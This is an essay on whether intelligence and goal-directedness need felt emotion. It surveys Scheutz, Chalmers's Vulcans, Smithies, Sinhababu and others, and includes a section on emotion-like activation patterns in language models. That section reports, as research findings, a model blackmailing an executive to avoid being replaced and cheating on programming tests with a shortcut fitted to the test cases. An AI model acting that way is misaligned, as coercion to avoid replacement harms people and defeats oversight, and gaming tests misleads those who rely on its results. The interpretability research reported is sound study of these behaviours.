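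In one set of experiments, the agents could sense their own energy and water levels, and mutation could change how these readings affected their movements. In every run, they evolved to move towards food and water more strongly the more they needed them. Fear-like states, which made agents keep away from others and from obstacles, were also likely to evolve, but anger-like states weren't. The researchers also compared simple agents like these with agents that could plan a route to food. Very simple planning wasn't worthwhile, especially when the researchers took the extra processing into account.

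Affective control did less well in conflicts over food. Groups whose members honestly displayed their fear did better than groups that gave no such signals. But the most successful agents kept a tally of their wins and losses and used it to decide who should get the food. They survived at a higher rate than agents with a general level of anxiety or a tendency to seek conflict.

Scheutz says that most of these experiments used a single rough estimate of the resources needed to run an agent, so they don't show exactly how much affective control requires. The agents and their world were also very simple. He argues that affect should do best when performance is judged against the resources used. A chess program that searches through many moves may win more games than one that picks moves according to states like frustration or pleasure, but it does far more computing. His results suggest that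 functional affect often lets a simple agent survive with few resources, but not that a more powerful agent would need it. The benefits came from how the agents' control systems worked, not from any feeling.

### Does the work need the conscious feeling?

Megill (2014), in *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that emotion plays a large part in human thinking. He imagines Baxter, a man without emotions, who pays little attention to his wife, forgets their anniversary, can't remember their wedding and may not recognize her when she walks in. Megill then asks whether people need the conscious experience of emotion for attention, memory and recognition, or whether something else could serve the same function.

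Megill distinguishes four possible positions on this question and rejects one, largely on empirical grounds. The other three suggest that feeling the emotion isn't essential in principle, even if it plays an important part in humans. For example, emotion seems to help people recognize faces, but software can recognize them too, and Megill mentions that jails use it to make sure they release the right prisoner. He concludes only that an unfeeling machine might be able to do all the work of emotion. He doesn't claim to show that anyone could build one that did it all at once.

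Vaidya (2025) goes further in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, arguing that a machine without feelings could still have some emotions. He thinks that anger essentially involves a judgment, but that no particular feeling or bodily state is essential to it, because people can regulate their emotions. For example, a woman who has learned to stay calm may still be angry with the brother who cheated her. If he is right, this is another way for step 1 to be true without supporting step 2.

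Luiz Pessoa, by contrast, argues that emotion and cognition are integrated, and that emotion is not an optional extra engineers could add to a finished reasoning system. Besides the car in the desert, his examples include robots on Mars that have to change their route and choose between priorities. Conscious Entities objects that none of this seems to require getting emotional. Pessoa may well be right that the brain has no separate part for emotion. But that would explain only how brains manage priorities, and the robot that gave up asking for directions managed one of its priorities with two numbers.

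A living body must keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits to survive. Damasio and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms think feelings began as the way a creature registers how well this is going. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms argues that a creature with several needs must decide which to meet first in unfamiliar situations, and that feelings such as thirst and suffocation allow it to do this. If so, a computer without such needs would have no feelings, and no concerns of its own to guide its thinking.

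This may explain why animals have feelings, but it supports step 1 only if no unfelt process could regulate a body or choose between needs. Scheutz's agents balanced hunger against thirst using two simple circuits. Solms can fairly reply that real bodies have more needs and less predictable surroundings, but it isn't clear why dealing with these would require feeling. Some people think hormones and other bodily processes are part of emotion, which would mean that no computer has emotions. Scheutz replies that a machine could still copy how those processes control behaviour, and that this may be all it needs for a task.

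### Emotion-like states in language models

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in the activations that are associated with a particular emotion. They can then "steer" the model by adding one of these patterns while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.

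The resulting patterns respond to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken a larger, more dangerous dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. The patterns also affected the model's stated preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

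Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model learns that a company executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Steering with "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed.

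Similar patterns exist in other models. Steering had measurable effects in all nine small models tested for *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces emotional expression to particular circuits and controls it by adjusting them. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone of a model's writing, although the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. But tone is weak evidence of affect, since an actor can sound furious without feeling angry.

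In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment that doesn't depend on tone. A model first wrote about visiting two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then ran the same text back through the model and steered it during the passages about one zone. The steering pattern was the difference between the model's activations for positive states, such as contentment and relief, and for negative ones, such as distress and dread. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

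The text was the same every time, so only the model's stored record of its earlier processing could affect the choice. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other, generally more so when the steering was stronger. The effect was nearly absent in a model that had only learned to predict text, and appeared mainly in a later stage of training, which uses examples of better and worse responses.

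Berg and Kaiser also gave one model a tool that removed the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% when the added pattern was random. It didn't reliably seek out positive steering. Berg and Kaiser say their results leave open whether the models experience anything.

These states clearly affect behaviour, but it is less clear that they amount to functional affect. Williams says they could instead be preferences, judgments of value or part of playing a role. In the blackmail test, for example, steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced the blackmail, so the effect can't have depended only on whether the pattern was positive or negative. It is also unclear whose states they are. Knowing that a friend is upset is different from being upset yourself, yet Claude uses the same patterns for its own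 replies, for users and for characters in stories. Berg and Kaiser similarly found that when the text described visits by a woman called Maya, steering during her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during its own.

Williams also complains that the three main studies he reviews, including Anthropic's, didn't test whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. Berg and Kaiser's removal tool comes closer to testing this, though they tried it on only one model.

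Step 1 says that intelligence can't do without these states, so it also needs more than evidence that they influence behaviour. Removing a state tests this better than adding one. Williams describes a study in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracked how much a model preferred each task. Adding it changed the model's choices, but removing it left ordinary choices essentially unchanged. This isn't decisive, because other parts of the model may have served the same function, but it doesn't support the idea that the model needed that state to choose.

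### Is this intelligence of the relevant kind?

One of Anthropic's programming tests shows how much such a system can do. The model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. This was cheating, but it was also skilful means-ends reasoning that depended on picking out a relevant fact from many irrelevant ones.

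The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, so the example doesn't show that a system can reason this well without functional affect. It does count against the claim that such reasoning requires felt affect, because nobody has established that the model feels anything. Defending step 1 by saying that the model must have feelings because it reasons so well would assume the connection between intelligence and feeling that step 1 is supposed to establish.

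The more common reply is that this isn't real intelligence. Seager, for instance, says that GPT-3 produced impressive language with no understanding behind it. If "understanding" means grasping something with feeling, then step 1 is again true only by definition. A critic can avoid this by naming an ability that machines would lack without feelings, such as following the point of a long conversation. The claim can then be tested, but if an apparently unfeeling machine passes, the critic can't fairly add that passing only counts when feelings are present.

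A better version of the reply limits step 1 to general intelligence in the broad sense, on the grounds that a system might find the quickest route to any goal and still have no basis for asking whether the goal is worth reaching. This claim is substantive but much narrower, since it no longer covers planning, programming and other instrumental intelligence.

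## Can a mind that feels nothing good or bad have goals of its own?

Someone may accept that an unfeeling machine could plan and calculate but doubt that anything would matter to it. On this view, the machine would find the shortest route to a goal, but the goal would belong to whoever built it. Immanuel Kant suggested something like this in his lectures on metaphysics. If rational beings lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, he said, nothing they knew about would move them, however much their understanding grew, and "everything would be the same to them".

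Chorost claims that wanting requires feeling. If Kant was right, so is Chorost, and step 1 is true of every being that acts on goals of its own. But this version of step 1 is false if a philosophical Vulcan, a conscious and intelligent being that feels nothing good or bad, could have such goals.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses Vulcans to ask which beings matter morally for their own sake. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and he concludes that a being that can't feel pleasure or pain can still matter. His case also includes a claim about motivation, which doesn't depend on whether the killing would be wrong.

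His Vulcans consciously see, think and act. They don't eat good food for enjoyment, and they show no anger or joy. But they may try to advance science or help the people around them because they judge these things important, and they may even act out of self-interest.

Chalmers knows of no human who is a Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. Like a Vulcan, she has almost no bad feelings, but she has plenty of good feelings to pursue.

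The argument therefore depends on whether Vulcans are possible. Chalmers points out that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to feel neither good nor bad, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point. People also do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. If motivation can occur without affect, he finds it hard to see why a being with no capacity for affect couldn't be motivated.

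This last step is the most doubtful, because feelings a person has at other times may give a neutral act its point. A woman may feel nothing as she puts the bins out, but she does it partly because she would hate the smell if she didn't. A Vulcan has no such feelings. Chalmers would answer that the Vulcan's judgment that something is important can give the act its point instead.

A Vulcan can't be pleased about anything, even in ways that don't require sensation. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, gives the example of an injured motorcyclist who has had so strong an anaesthetic that he has no sensations, but who can still be pleased that he survived. A Vulcan mathematician feels no curiosity about a theorem and no satisfaction when a proof works. It is easy to picture a keen but reserved professor instead, but that professor still has some affect.

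### The man who turns on radios

Smithies thinks a being matters for its own sake only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. He says we can imagine Vulcans who are motivated to do everything that people do, but he argues that they would have no desires and no reasons of their own for what they did.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it's off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies adds that the man takes no pleasure in a playing radio or in the thought of one. The man acts on his beliefs, and would leave a radio alone if he thought the switch would set off a bomb, so this isn't a reflex. But Quinn couldn't see how the man's state gave him any reason to turn on radios, even when doing so had no downside.

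By a "justifying reason", Smithies means something that makes an action sensible given what the agent has to go on, and not merely something that causes it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. An urge to do something isn't enough to give a being such a reason. The man with the radios has the urge but no reason.
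3. A belief that something is good isn't enough either. If the belief is groundless, it justifies nothing. If it has good grounds, those grounds do the justifying.
4. Taking pleasure in the thought of something for its own sake does give a being some reason to bring it about.
5. A Vulcan can't take pleasure in anything, so it has no reasons of this kind, and nothing is good or bad for it.

Chalmers replies that the man does want to turn on radios and has at least some reason to, though not an especially good one. He also thinks Vulcans are quite unlike this man, because they believe their ends are important. He answers point 3 by saying that the same reasoning would threaten beliefs about mathematics. Those beliefs can't all rest on further beliefs, yet people don't conclude that mathematics must rest on feelings. Some beliefs may be justified without further support, or by intuition, or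 by how well they fit together, and beliefs about value may be too.

Point 4 is also open to question. Smithies says pleasure can end the chain of reasons because feeling pleased about something is already viewing it as good, and we can feel pleased for no further reason. But if a drug gave the man a warm glow at the thought of a playing radio, Smithies's view implies that he would then have some reason to go round turning radios on. It isn't obvious that the glow would be a better reason than the urge was.

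Even if the whole argument succeeds, the man will keep turning on radios. Likewise, a program that maximizes paperclips may keep making them even if its work is pointless from its own perspective. It would stop for that reason only if intelligent agents stop doing what they have no reason to do, which Smithies doesn't claim. He also allows that some moral reasons may not depend on anyone's desires, so a Vulcan might have a reason to rescue a drowning child even though nothing is good or bad for the Vulcan.

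### Must motivation be conscious?

The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes a position between Chalmers's and Smithies's, holding that a being matters if it has conscious states that motivate it by presenting it with reasons to act. Pain, for example, can give someone a reason to drop a hot pan. A calm, conscious judgment that a cause is worth supporting might also motivate in this way, although Roelofs is unsure whether Vulcans are possible.

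Smithies also imagines a Blob, a creature that drifts along the sea floor and can't move itself. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it is indifferent to them and to its own survival. Neither the Blob nor a Vulcan mathematician has any affect, yet only the mathematician seems to have a goal. Consciousness and thought therefore don't automatically produce goals. A mind needs something more, and the mathematician example suggests this could be motivation without feeling.

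Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, asks why the motivation has to be conscious. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that works just as a human does but has no experiences. It would still make plans and carry them out. Roelofs objects that empathizing with a zombie is a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings they lack. So Shepherd imagines a zombie that works like a Vulcan. It claims no feelings and asks only that others take its goals and plans seriously. He finds no good reason to empathize with a conscious Vulcan while refusing to empathize with this zombie.

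Shepherd also finds the opposite view somewhat compelling. The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines angels who do what is right because it is right, but don't feel good when they succeed or bad when they fail. DeGrazia doubts that the angels have anything at stake, or even that "values" and "aims" are the right words for what they have. Shepherd says that perhaps we should worry no more about such a being than about switching off a supercomputer.

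These reactions are mainly about whether we should care what happens to such a being. It could pursue goals even if nobody should care. But DeGrazia's doubt about the word "aims" raises the question of what it takes to want something.

### Three accounts of desire

Many philosophers think of a desire as a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A man who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there.

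Others think of desire as a felt attraction. Smithies holds in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. On a third account, people want at least some things because they judge them good or worth pursuing. Chalmers thinks his desire to advance science may be like this, and calls such desires "Kantian".

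| What wanting something is | Does a Vulcan want to prove a theorem? | Does a paperclip-maximizing program want paperclips? |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | Yes, if it does what it believes will lead to a proof | Yes, if it does what it believes will lead to paperclips |
| A felt attraction | No, though it may work on the proof all its life | No, unless it can feel pleasure or displeasure |
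| A judgment that the thing is good | Yes, if it judges that the proof is worth having | Only if it judges that paperclips are good, and doesn't merely make them |

Each account has trouble with some cases. For the first, these include the man with the radios and Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and unable to behave in any way, but who care a great deal about the local weather. They can want sunshine even though they have no disposition to do anything about it.

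The third account makes wanting too intellectual. Small children and animals want things without judging them to be good. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn Jim in, so his desire to help can't be a judgment that helping is right. But a defender of Vulcans only needs to claim that a judgment can give rise to a desire, not that every desire comes from one.

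The second account explains how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel. You don't have to watch your own behaviour, as you would with somebody else. But the account seems to leave out some desires. Fred Feldman describes Bob, who walks a long way in the hot sun to buy beer and doesn't enjoy the walk, and someone else who does his duty for its own sake and gets no pleasure from it.

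Smithies answers that Bob may feel some pleasure in making progress towards the beer. If he feels none, he doesn't want to walk. He walks because he wants beer and believes walking is the only way to get it. If the dutiful man takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing his duty, he doesn't want to do it either, but does it because he believes it is right. This is a reasonable way to talk, since people do say "I don't want to, but I have to".

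According to the answer about duty, a belief about what is right can move a person who has no desire to act on it. If so, a Vulcan's belief that a proof is worth having could presumably move the Vulcan to finish it, though Smithies would not call this motivation a desire.

The disagreement is partly about what "want" means. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes a behavioural sense, in which a person who wants something is disposed to try to get it, from a more robust sense, in which the person is genuinely attracted to it. The robust sense may matter more for whether someone's life is going well. But Bostrom defines a final goal by what an agent pursues, so the orthogonality thesis requires only the behavioural sense.

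### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has produced the best-known evidence that pursuing something and enjoying it can occur separately. He distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Chalmers cites this work for the view that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, each of which can operate without the other. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, has a much larger role in wanting than in liking.

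Smithies summarizes the main experiments, in which researchers changed the amount of dopamine in rats' brains and used the animals' reactions to food as signs of pleasure or disgust:

| Dopamine | Pursuit of food | Reaction to eating it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by injecting amphetamine | Rats hurried faster towards sugary food, and could be moved to eat food that seemed to disgust them | They licked their lips no more than usual at the sugary food, and wiped their mouths and shook their heads at the disgusting food |
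| Depleted | Rats showed little interest in food, and could starve unless someone fed them | They showed the usual signs of pleasure when fed sugary food |

The second group could apparently still enjoy food but didn't seek it, while the first group tried harder to get food that they seemed to enjoy no more than before. This counts against the view that animals pursue things in proportion to the pleasure those things give them. But it doesn't show that an animal that had never felt pleasure could have goals, because these rats could still feel pleasure and may have first come to want sugar because they liked it. Lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of pleasure, since it shows how a rat reacts, not what it feels.

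Human cases are harder to interpret. Anhedonia, a symptom associated with major depression, is usually described as a reduced ability to feel pleasure. But Chalmers notes that some accounts put more weight on reduced motivation, so it isn't a clear example of losing pleasure while keeping motivation. Refreshing a news page after it has stopped being enjoyable also resembles wanting without liking, but boredom or worry may be driving the habit.

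Smithies says the experiments don't threaten his account of desire. He thinks the rats with extra dopamine probably felt no pleasure at the prospect of the disgusting food. If so, they were like the man with the radios, with a motive to eat it but no desire or reason to. This protects his account, but he has to accept that an animal can pursue something without being attracted to it. Anyone who says that goals depend on pleasure must therefore mean more by "goals" than pursuit.

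### Do language agents want anything?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires, whether or not they feel pleasure. They discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored text recording what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville.

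One of these agents started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. If wanting is a disposition to act, the agent wanted to hold a party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same answer on two other accounts of desire. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. The agent's many conversations would have little to connect them without the goal of holding a party. Jerry Fodor held that a desire is an internal representation with a meaning and the right effects on behaviour. The agent's memory contains plain English sentences about what it wants, and these affect what it does.

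They accept that the answer may be no if desire is defined by its place in human psychology. They also accept that these agents have no desires if desire is a disposition to feel pleasure and the agents can't be conscious. But they can conceive of someone acting from duty without pleasure. They add that if advanced aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens wanted things before we knew whether they were conscious. Smithies could reply that we would know only what the aliens pursued.

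Heathwood's distinction raises a harder objection, because the agent may be disposed to arrange a party without being attracted to the idea. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that being attracted to an action may mean having a desire for it that formed in the normal way. On this view, an agent is attracted to an action if it arrived at that action by reasoning from its basic goals rather than, for example, out of habit.

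This explains how the agent could be attracted to inviting its neighbours, but not how it could be attracted to the party itself. The party was its basic goal, which it had because somebody wrote it into the agent's description. By this test, the man with the radios would be attracted to visiting an electrical shop if he worked out that it was full of radios, but his interest in radios would be just as strange as before.

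The party could be the agent's own goal even though its programmers could have replaced it by typing a different sentence. People don't choose their first desires either, but get them from evolution and upbringing. Perhaps they make some of these desires their own by examining them and deciding to keep them.

### Examining one's own goals

A Vulcan could do much of this examining. Suppose it has spent years trying to prove a theorem and learns that the theorem is false, or that its work is using up money needed for medicine, which it judges more important. In either case, it can change course without feeling disappointed or guilty. It runs into difficulty when it asks why mathematics is worth doing at all. A human mathematician might say that mathematics is fascinating, but the Vulcan can say only that knowledge is good, and perhaps give further reasons for thinking so.

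Smithies thinks these reasons have to end in something the being can feel pleased about, so the Vulcan's reasons have no foundation. Chalmers thinks they can end in a basic judgment, as reasoning in mathematics does. Whether step 1 holds for general intelligence in the broad sense depends largely on which of them is right. The comparison with mathematics at least shows that Smithies needs a special reason to think that judgments about value, unlike other judgments, must begin with feelings.

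Even if Smithies is right, having feelings wouldn't necessarily give a mind better goals. Suppose engineers changed the paperclip program to feel intense pleasure at the thought of more paperclips. Smithies's account implies that it would then genuinely want them and have some reason to make them. Its feelings would lead it away from paperclips only if it learned something from them about value that didn't depend on what it enjoyed.

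## Does feeling pleasure or pain show that it is good or bad?

A program that felt intense pleasure at the thought of paperclips would want more of them. According to step 2, it could also notice that the good thing was the pleasure itself, and that paperclips were only its way of getting it. It might then start to care about other pleasures, including those of beings with no interest in paperclips. *Introspective hedonism*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the underlying view that we can know the value of pleasure and pain directly, by looking inward.

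People who argue that feeling pleasure shows it is good usually also conclude that it is the only good. Classical utilitarianism requires this further claim, but someone who thinks friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake can reject it and still agree that the pleasure of a hot bath is good.

### Jonatas Müller's argument from certainty

Jonatas Müller claims that a feeling, unlike the outside world, can't be an illusion. Good feelings feel good and bad feelings feel bad, so he concludes that people know their value directly. In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, he adds that people value everything else by inference, intuition or arbitrary choice, and can justify these values only by connecting them to something they know directly to be good.

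Jonatas Müller says masochists like pain only in particular settings, where it brings a good feeling or relieves a bad one. They are no more willing than other people to put their hands in boiling water. If he is right, masochism is not a counterexample to the claim that pain always feels bad.

The argument wrongly assumes that certainty determines what matters. A mother can be more certain of her own headache than of her son's existence, since he might be part of a simulation, but she has no reason to conclude that only the headache matters. Jonatas Müller accepts something like this when he discounts other people's feelings only slightly for uncertainty. By the same reasoning, someone slightly less sure of the value of knowledge than of the value of pleasure should give knowledge slightly less weight rather than none.

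He also argues that nothing could matter in a universe without consciousness. That may be true, but such a universe would also contain no friendship or knowledge. The argument therefore doesn't show that feelings are the only things that matter in our universe.

### Sinhababu's Reliability Argument

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), doesn't rely on certainty. He argues that introspection is reliable enough to trust and that other sources of moral belief are not. His Reliability Argument has three premises:

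1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is independently reliable.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The first premise is a definition. If a method produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, it is 95.4% reliable. If that is all you know about one of those beliefs, you should be 95.4% confident in it.

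Phenomenal introspection means attending to what an experience is like. By using it, you can learn that a sound seems loud, even if you are dreaming the sound. Sinhababu thinks we can extend this method from loudness to goodness, much as Galileo used a telescope to study the sky after it had worked on distant things on Earth.

The third premise rests largely on moral disagreement. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Whole societies have thought slavery or genocide right. When people contradict each other about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong. Widespread disagreement therefore means that many moral beliefs are false, and any method that produces most moral beliefs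 must be unreliable. Sinhababu adds that evolution probably shaped these beliefs to help people survive, not to be true.

The word "independently" excludes methods that only pass on moral beliefs, such as taking a wise aunt's advice, which is only as reliable as the aunt.

People disagree about the value of pleasure too, and some have thought that sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu replies that such beliefs come from guilt or disgust, which can overpower introspection. But people who believe in other values can give a similar reply, saying that careful reflection shows genocide to be wrong and that people approved of it out of hatred or greed. Sinhababu would ask for independent evidence that such reflection is reliable. They could point to the success of reasoning in mathematics, though it has produced far more agreement there than in ethics.

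Even if the third premise is true, it only gives us reason to doubt that other things are good, not to conclude that they aren't. Sinhababu accepts this and defends a form of hedonism that leaves open whether anything besides pleasure is good.

The second premise is less secure. Introspection is generally reliable about what experiences are like, such as how loud or bright they are. But whether something is morally good may be a different kind of question, one that introspection can't settle.

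### Sinhababu's Universality Argument

Sinhababu's answer is that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, so anyone who can detect pleasure can detect goodness. He defends this with a second argument:

1. Something is good exactly when it should please every possible moral perceiver. This means any being that can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes them to represent the world.
2. Something should please a being exactly when it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
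3. The only thing that makes pleasure accurate for all these beings is pleasure.

Sinhababu supports the second premise by comparing feelings with sight. If you are looking at a triangle, you should see a triangle, because then your experience matches the world. He thinks feelings such as hope and horror also represent the world, so saying we should feel horror at something means that horror would represent it accurately.

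The third premise depends on what pleasure represents. Some representations are accurate because they are like what they represent. A quotation repeats the speaker's words, and "vroom vroom" sounds like a car. If pleasure works this way, it accurately represents other pleasure, no matter who feels it. Hope is then accurate about future happiness because it is pleasant, and horror is accurate about suffering because it is unpleasant. If pleasure instead represented whatever usually causes it, it would represent different things for different beings, and there would be no single moral standard.

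But many representations, such as the word "car", don't resemble what they represent. When a man is delighted that his sister has passed her exam, his delight seems to be about the result, not about other feelings like it. Sinhababu prefers resemblance mainly because it gives all moral perceivers the same standard. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that there is such a standard.

His definition of a moral perceiver also excludes any being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure. So even if the argument works, nothing should please or displease a Vulcan or an unfeeling paperclip program.

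### Goodness as part of what pleasure is like

Sharon Rawlette argues in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, written under the name Sharon Hewitt), that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and that "goodness" is the only accurate word for it. In her view, all unpleasant experiences share the opposite quality, badness, and we get our ideas of good and bad from these feelings, much as we get our idea of yellow from seeing it. She also defends this view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016).

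On this view, the pleasure of eating a cake is itself good and doesn't reveal any goodness in the cake. The cake is good only because it produces pleasure.

The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street think the badness of pain depends on how we react to it. Korsgaard says someone who reports a pain is announcing a strong impulse to change their condition. She says lying down or taking a tranquillizer helps even though the sensation stays the same, and asks how the painfulness could then be in the sensation. If she is right, pain seems bad because of how our own motivation feels to us. Evolution could have given us this motivation whether or not anything is really good or bad.

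Hewitt agrees that a stabbing or burning sensation isn't bad in itself. But she thinks pain normally also includes a feeling of badness, and that this feeling is more than a tendency to avoid something. She describes a patient who smiled and laughed when a researcher stimulated her brain, until one day she angrily said she didn't enjoy it at all. Newborn babies can't plan how to avoid pain, but most people think they can feel it. And if someone's spinal cord is severed, their leg may pull away from something harmful without them feeling any pain.

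These cases are good evidence that suffering isn't just behaviour. They are weaker evidence against Korsgaard's view, because someone can feel an urge without acting on it. Perhaps felt badness is what it is like to want something to stop. Hewitt would say that this feeling is badness itself, so it can't seem bad without being bad.

### From feeling good to being good

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith imagines a hedonist arguing with a nihilist, who thinks nothing is really good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and that people can't be wrong about how their own pleasure feels. But he thinks this is a fact about their experience, and that accepting it doesn't commit him to thinking anyone has a reason to produce more pleasure.

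Some moral realists believe that goodness is a property over and above everything in the natural world. We might then learn all about pleasure through introspection without learning whether it is good. Carlsmith points out that we would have the same attitudes to pleasure even if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead.

Rawlette and Sinhababu avoid this problem by identifying goodness with pleasure. But then we learn from introspection only that pleasure is pleasant, and we need some other reason to accept the identification. Rawlette's reason is an account of what the word "good" means and how we acquire the concept. Carlsmith argues that we can't check such an account just by introspecting on pleasure.

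A common objection to such accounts is that people can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Hewitt replies that "good" often means good all things considered. A smoker who knows that smoking harms his lungs, for example, may doubt that the pleasure of a cigarette is good. People can also confuse the value of a pleasure with the value of things they associate with it. These points explain many doubts about whether pleasure is good, but they don't obviously explain why someone might see nothing good in a torturer's private enjoyment even after setting aside all its effects.

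It is also possible that pleasure is good only for the person who feels it, while it lasts. When Anna has a toothache, she may learn that it is bad for her without learning that it gives anyone else a reason to help. But Hewitt thinks pain feels like something that anyone who can stop it ought to stop. She adds that the feeling doesn't refer to any person or action, so nothing in it limits its badness to Anna.

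Sinhababu compares pleasure with the experience of seeing a lemon's yellow. If your experience of yellow is bright and other people's is the same, theirs must be bright too. Likewise, if your pleasure is good and theirs is like it, theirs must also be good.

An egoist can accept the comparison and say that each person's pleasure is good for that person. Hewitt's appeal to introspection would rule this out, but she admits that people's introspection may reflect theories they already hold. It is also hard to see how Anna's pain could contain a demand on everybody if it doesn't refer to anyone.

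### Do all pleasures have a common feel?

Hewitt and Sinhababu both think that pleasures share a felt quality. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for one in *The Methods of Ethics* and could find only that people regard their pleasures as desirable. Chris Heathwood has a similar theory, on which a sensation is pleasant because you want to be having it. In *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin (2026) illustrates this theory with the sweetness and crunch of ice cream with pistachios, jam and honey.

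If that is why pleasure is good, getting what you want may be what is good. People want many things besides experiences. For example, a woman may want to know how her father died, even though she expects the truth to be painful. Step 2 would then support a theory on which satisfying her wish is good in itself, rather than hedonism.

Hewitt defends the idea of a common feel by citing experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues. People rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found combinations of sensations, such as sweetness and sourness, or cold and tiredness. When they could adjust one of the two, they tended to choose the combinations with the highest total ratings. Later experiments found the same when people weighed cold against playing a video game, or pain against money.

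So people can compare very different experiences on a single scale. But the scale could measure how much they want each experience, not a feeling that the experiences share. Shops likewise put bread and haircuts on a single scale of prices. Hewitt accepts that the experiments don't prove that such a feeling exists.

She also points out that physical pain and emotional distress involve some of the same brain areas, and that opiates reduce signs of both. These findings suggest that the two may feel similar in some way, but don't show whether the quality they share is badness.

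Perhaps people fail to notice the feeling that all pleasures share because they are looking for a separate ingredient. Hewitt borrows the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness may be like volume, which every sound has but nobody can hear on its own. Sinhababu adds that even if different pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways, each might have its own kind of goodness. Pleasures could then still be good, but they would be harder to add up.

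Kinakin argues that Heathwood's theory conflicts with representationalism, a popular view of consciousness on which what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. Representationalists say that if you try to attend to your experience of honey, you end up attending to the sweetness of the honey. But according to Kinakin, a theory like Heathwood's requires people to be directly aware of the experience itself. Introspective hedonism seems to require this too, since otherwise nobody could look inward and find that pleasure is good. Kinakin also thinks that representationalists struggle to explain why people take painkillers, since most people take them to get rid of an experience. If he is right, this gives us a reason to doubt representationalism and removes one obstacle to introspective hedonism.

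### Pain that people don't mind

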